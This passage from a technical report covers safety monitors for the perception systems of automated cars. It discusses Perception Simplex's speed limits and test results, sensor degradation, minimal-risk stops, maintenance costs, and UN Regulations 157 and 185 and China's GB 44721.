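where *a* is the car's deceleration and *L* is the computing delay. For the back of a car 0.75 metres tall, with a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds, Bansal and colleagues calculate a limit of 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h. That corresponds to a *D* of about 21 metres. The formula also shows the cost of waiting to confirm an alarm. An extra 0.2 seconds lowers the limit to about 59 km/h, and an extra half-second lowers it to 52 km/h.

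In 2,400 simulated runs, the researchers placed a vehicle 10 to 100 metres ahead of the car. In some runs, they removed that vehicle from Apollo's detections. Below the speed limit, the safety layer did as well in these runs as a car that braked from the first moment. Above the limit, there were more collisions. There would probably have been even more without false detections, which sometimes made the car brake early and gave it extra room.

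The researchers also tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, in which it had to find 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. In an automatic comparison, 7,402 counted as detected. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had found those too. They attributed 153 of the mismatches to inaccurate labels and 10 to split detections. This is a strong result for clear weather, but it would be more convincing if someone else had judged the doubtful cases. Fog shortens the LiDAR's range, so the speed limit has to be lower in fog.

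The evidence on needless braking is more limited. In a simulation with an obstacle in the next lane, brief false detections caused some extra braking but hardly changed the car's speed. The simulation covered only one low-speed scenario, and the study does not report how many false alarms occurred per hour.

The design also prioritises detecting real objects over ignoring ghosts. Suppose dust or a laser attack creates a cluster of points 8 metres ahead, and Apollo correctly leaves it off its list. The safety layer would treat the omission as an error and brake. A shadow check on the cluster could help, but if it could cancel the braking, its errors could weaken the safety guarantee.

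Braking is also the safety layer's only response. If Apollo detects a deer and plans to hit it rather than swerve into another vehicle, the safety layer does not intervene, because it cannot determine which collision is worse.

### What remains when a sensor is lost

If mud covers the LiDAR, a monitor can no longer compare it with the camera. If the car also has radar, the monitor can still compare the radar with the camera, but with only two sensors, comparison alone can't show which one is faulty. Single-sensor checks on the camera and radar still work, but most of them can't reveal missed objects.

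Losing a sensor therefore makes both the car's perception and the checks on it less reliable, which is a good reason to slow down. In the example from *Perception Simplex*, halving the distance at which detection is certain would lower the maximum safe speed from 64 to 45 km/h.

A "minimal risk condition" is the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip safely, usually a stop. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues that a car needs a hierarchy of these conditions to cope with different kinds of degradation. A car with one dirty camera may be able to drive slowly to a depot. If it has lost most of its view ahead, stopping in its lane may be the least dangerous option, even though a stationary car on a fast road is a hazard.

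A car can hand control to its driver only if the monitor gives enough warning. Tesla's monitor did not do so in several of the crashes that NHTSA reviewed. For a car with no driver, the *Connected Dependability Cage* includes a remote control centre. An operator can see the camera images and LiDAR data, change the driving mode, order an emergency stop or drive the car remotely. This works only if the remaining sensors and the radio link provide a usable view.

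### Hardware, computing and upkeep

A single-sensor check needs no new hardware if the car has enough computing power, and some checks need very little. The LiDAR algorithm in *Perception Simplex* took 7 milliseconds on average, compared with 69 for Apollo's object detection. ADoPT took at least 0.7 seconds per scan.

The cost of a discrepancy monitor depends on which sensors the car already has. A robotaxi with cameras, LiDAR and radar needs mostly software, although it may also have to run a separate detector for each sensor. A camera-only car would need a second type of sensor, along with its mounting, wiring and cleaning.

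Keeping a simple channel separate from a complex one also takes work. Nesti and colleagues ran both on one computer, using software that stops them from interfering with each other. They had to divide the processor cores and connection ports between the channels, and they needed several attempts to get the link between the two right. They say this complexity can slow development.

Every additional sensor needs calibrating when it is installed and again after a knock or repair. In the Volkswagen tests, each sensor was calibrated to the centre of the rear axle, so all of them shared one set of coordinates and replacing one didn't require recalibrating the rest. Single-sensor checks avoid this work if they use only the sensor's own coordinates, but learned checks may need retraining when the sensor model or the roads change.

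False alarms also add to the work of maintaining the system. The Volkswagen project's sensors generate about 33 gigabytes of data per kilometre, which is too much to keep, so the system records a scene when a monitor raises an alarm. Somebody then has to work out which recordings show a real problem. At 36 false alarms an hour, a fleet of 100 cars driving ten hours a day would produce 36,000 useless recordings a day.

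### What the rules require

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane without continuous input from the driver, at up to 130 km/h. It defines a "self-check" that continuously looks for failures and checks the sensors' detection range. The stated range must allow for wear over the vehicle's lifetime. The system's top speed depends on what the sensors can do in the current conditions, and the system must manage all situations, including failures.

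The regulation counts the loss of one sensor as a failure, but as a severe failure only if something else also affects safe operation. If a severe failure occurs, or the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre". These provisions refer to "the sensing system" without specifying the number or type of sensors. They don't require redundancy, but they make it useful, because a car with overlapping sensors can cope better with losing one.

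A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, No. 185, covers fully driverless vehicles. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in use and a "safety case", a documented argument that the system is safe.

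The regulation doesn't appear to require a second kind of sensor. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), by CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, calls it "technology-neutral" and says it doesn't tie suppliers to a single technical solution. A manufacturer could therefore argue for cameras alone or for several kinds of sensor, but would need evidence for either choice. CLEPA expects the rules to take effect around late 2026 or early 2027.

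Guidance on the details is still being developed. Under one proposal, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities" means any failure in the system's ability to drive in the conditions it was designed for. That would include a sensor too degraded for the car to drive safely. Another proposal, from August 2026, concerns which failures manufacturers must report, and its wording covers a loss of redundancy, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under a third, the car should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that the requirements don't specify how it should reach that state.

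China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, is more specific about stopping. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. If the person responsible for taking over fails to do so, the car must be able to change lanes and aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the car may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes reaching the roadside unsafe.
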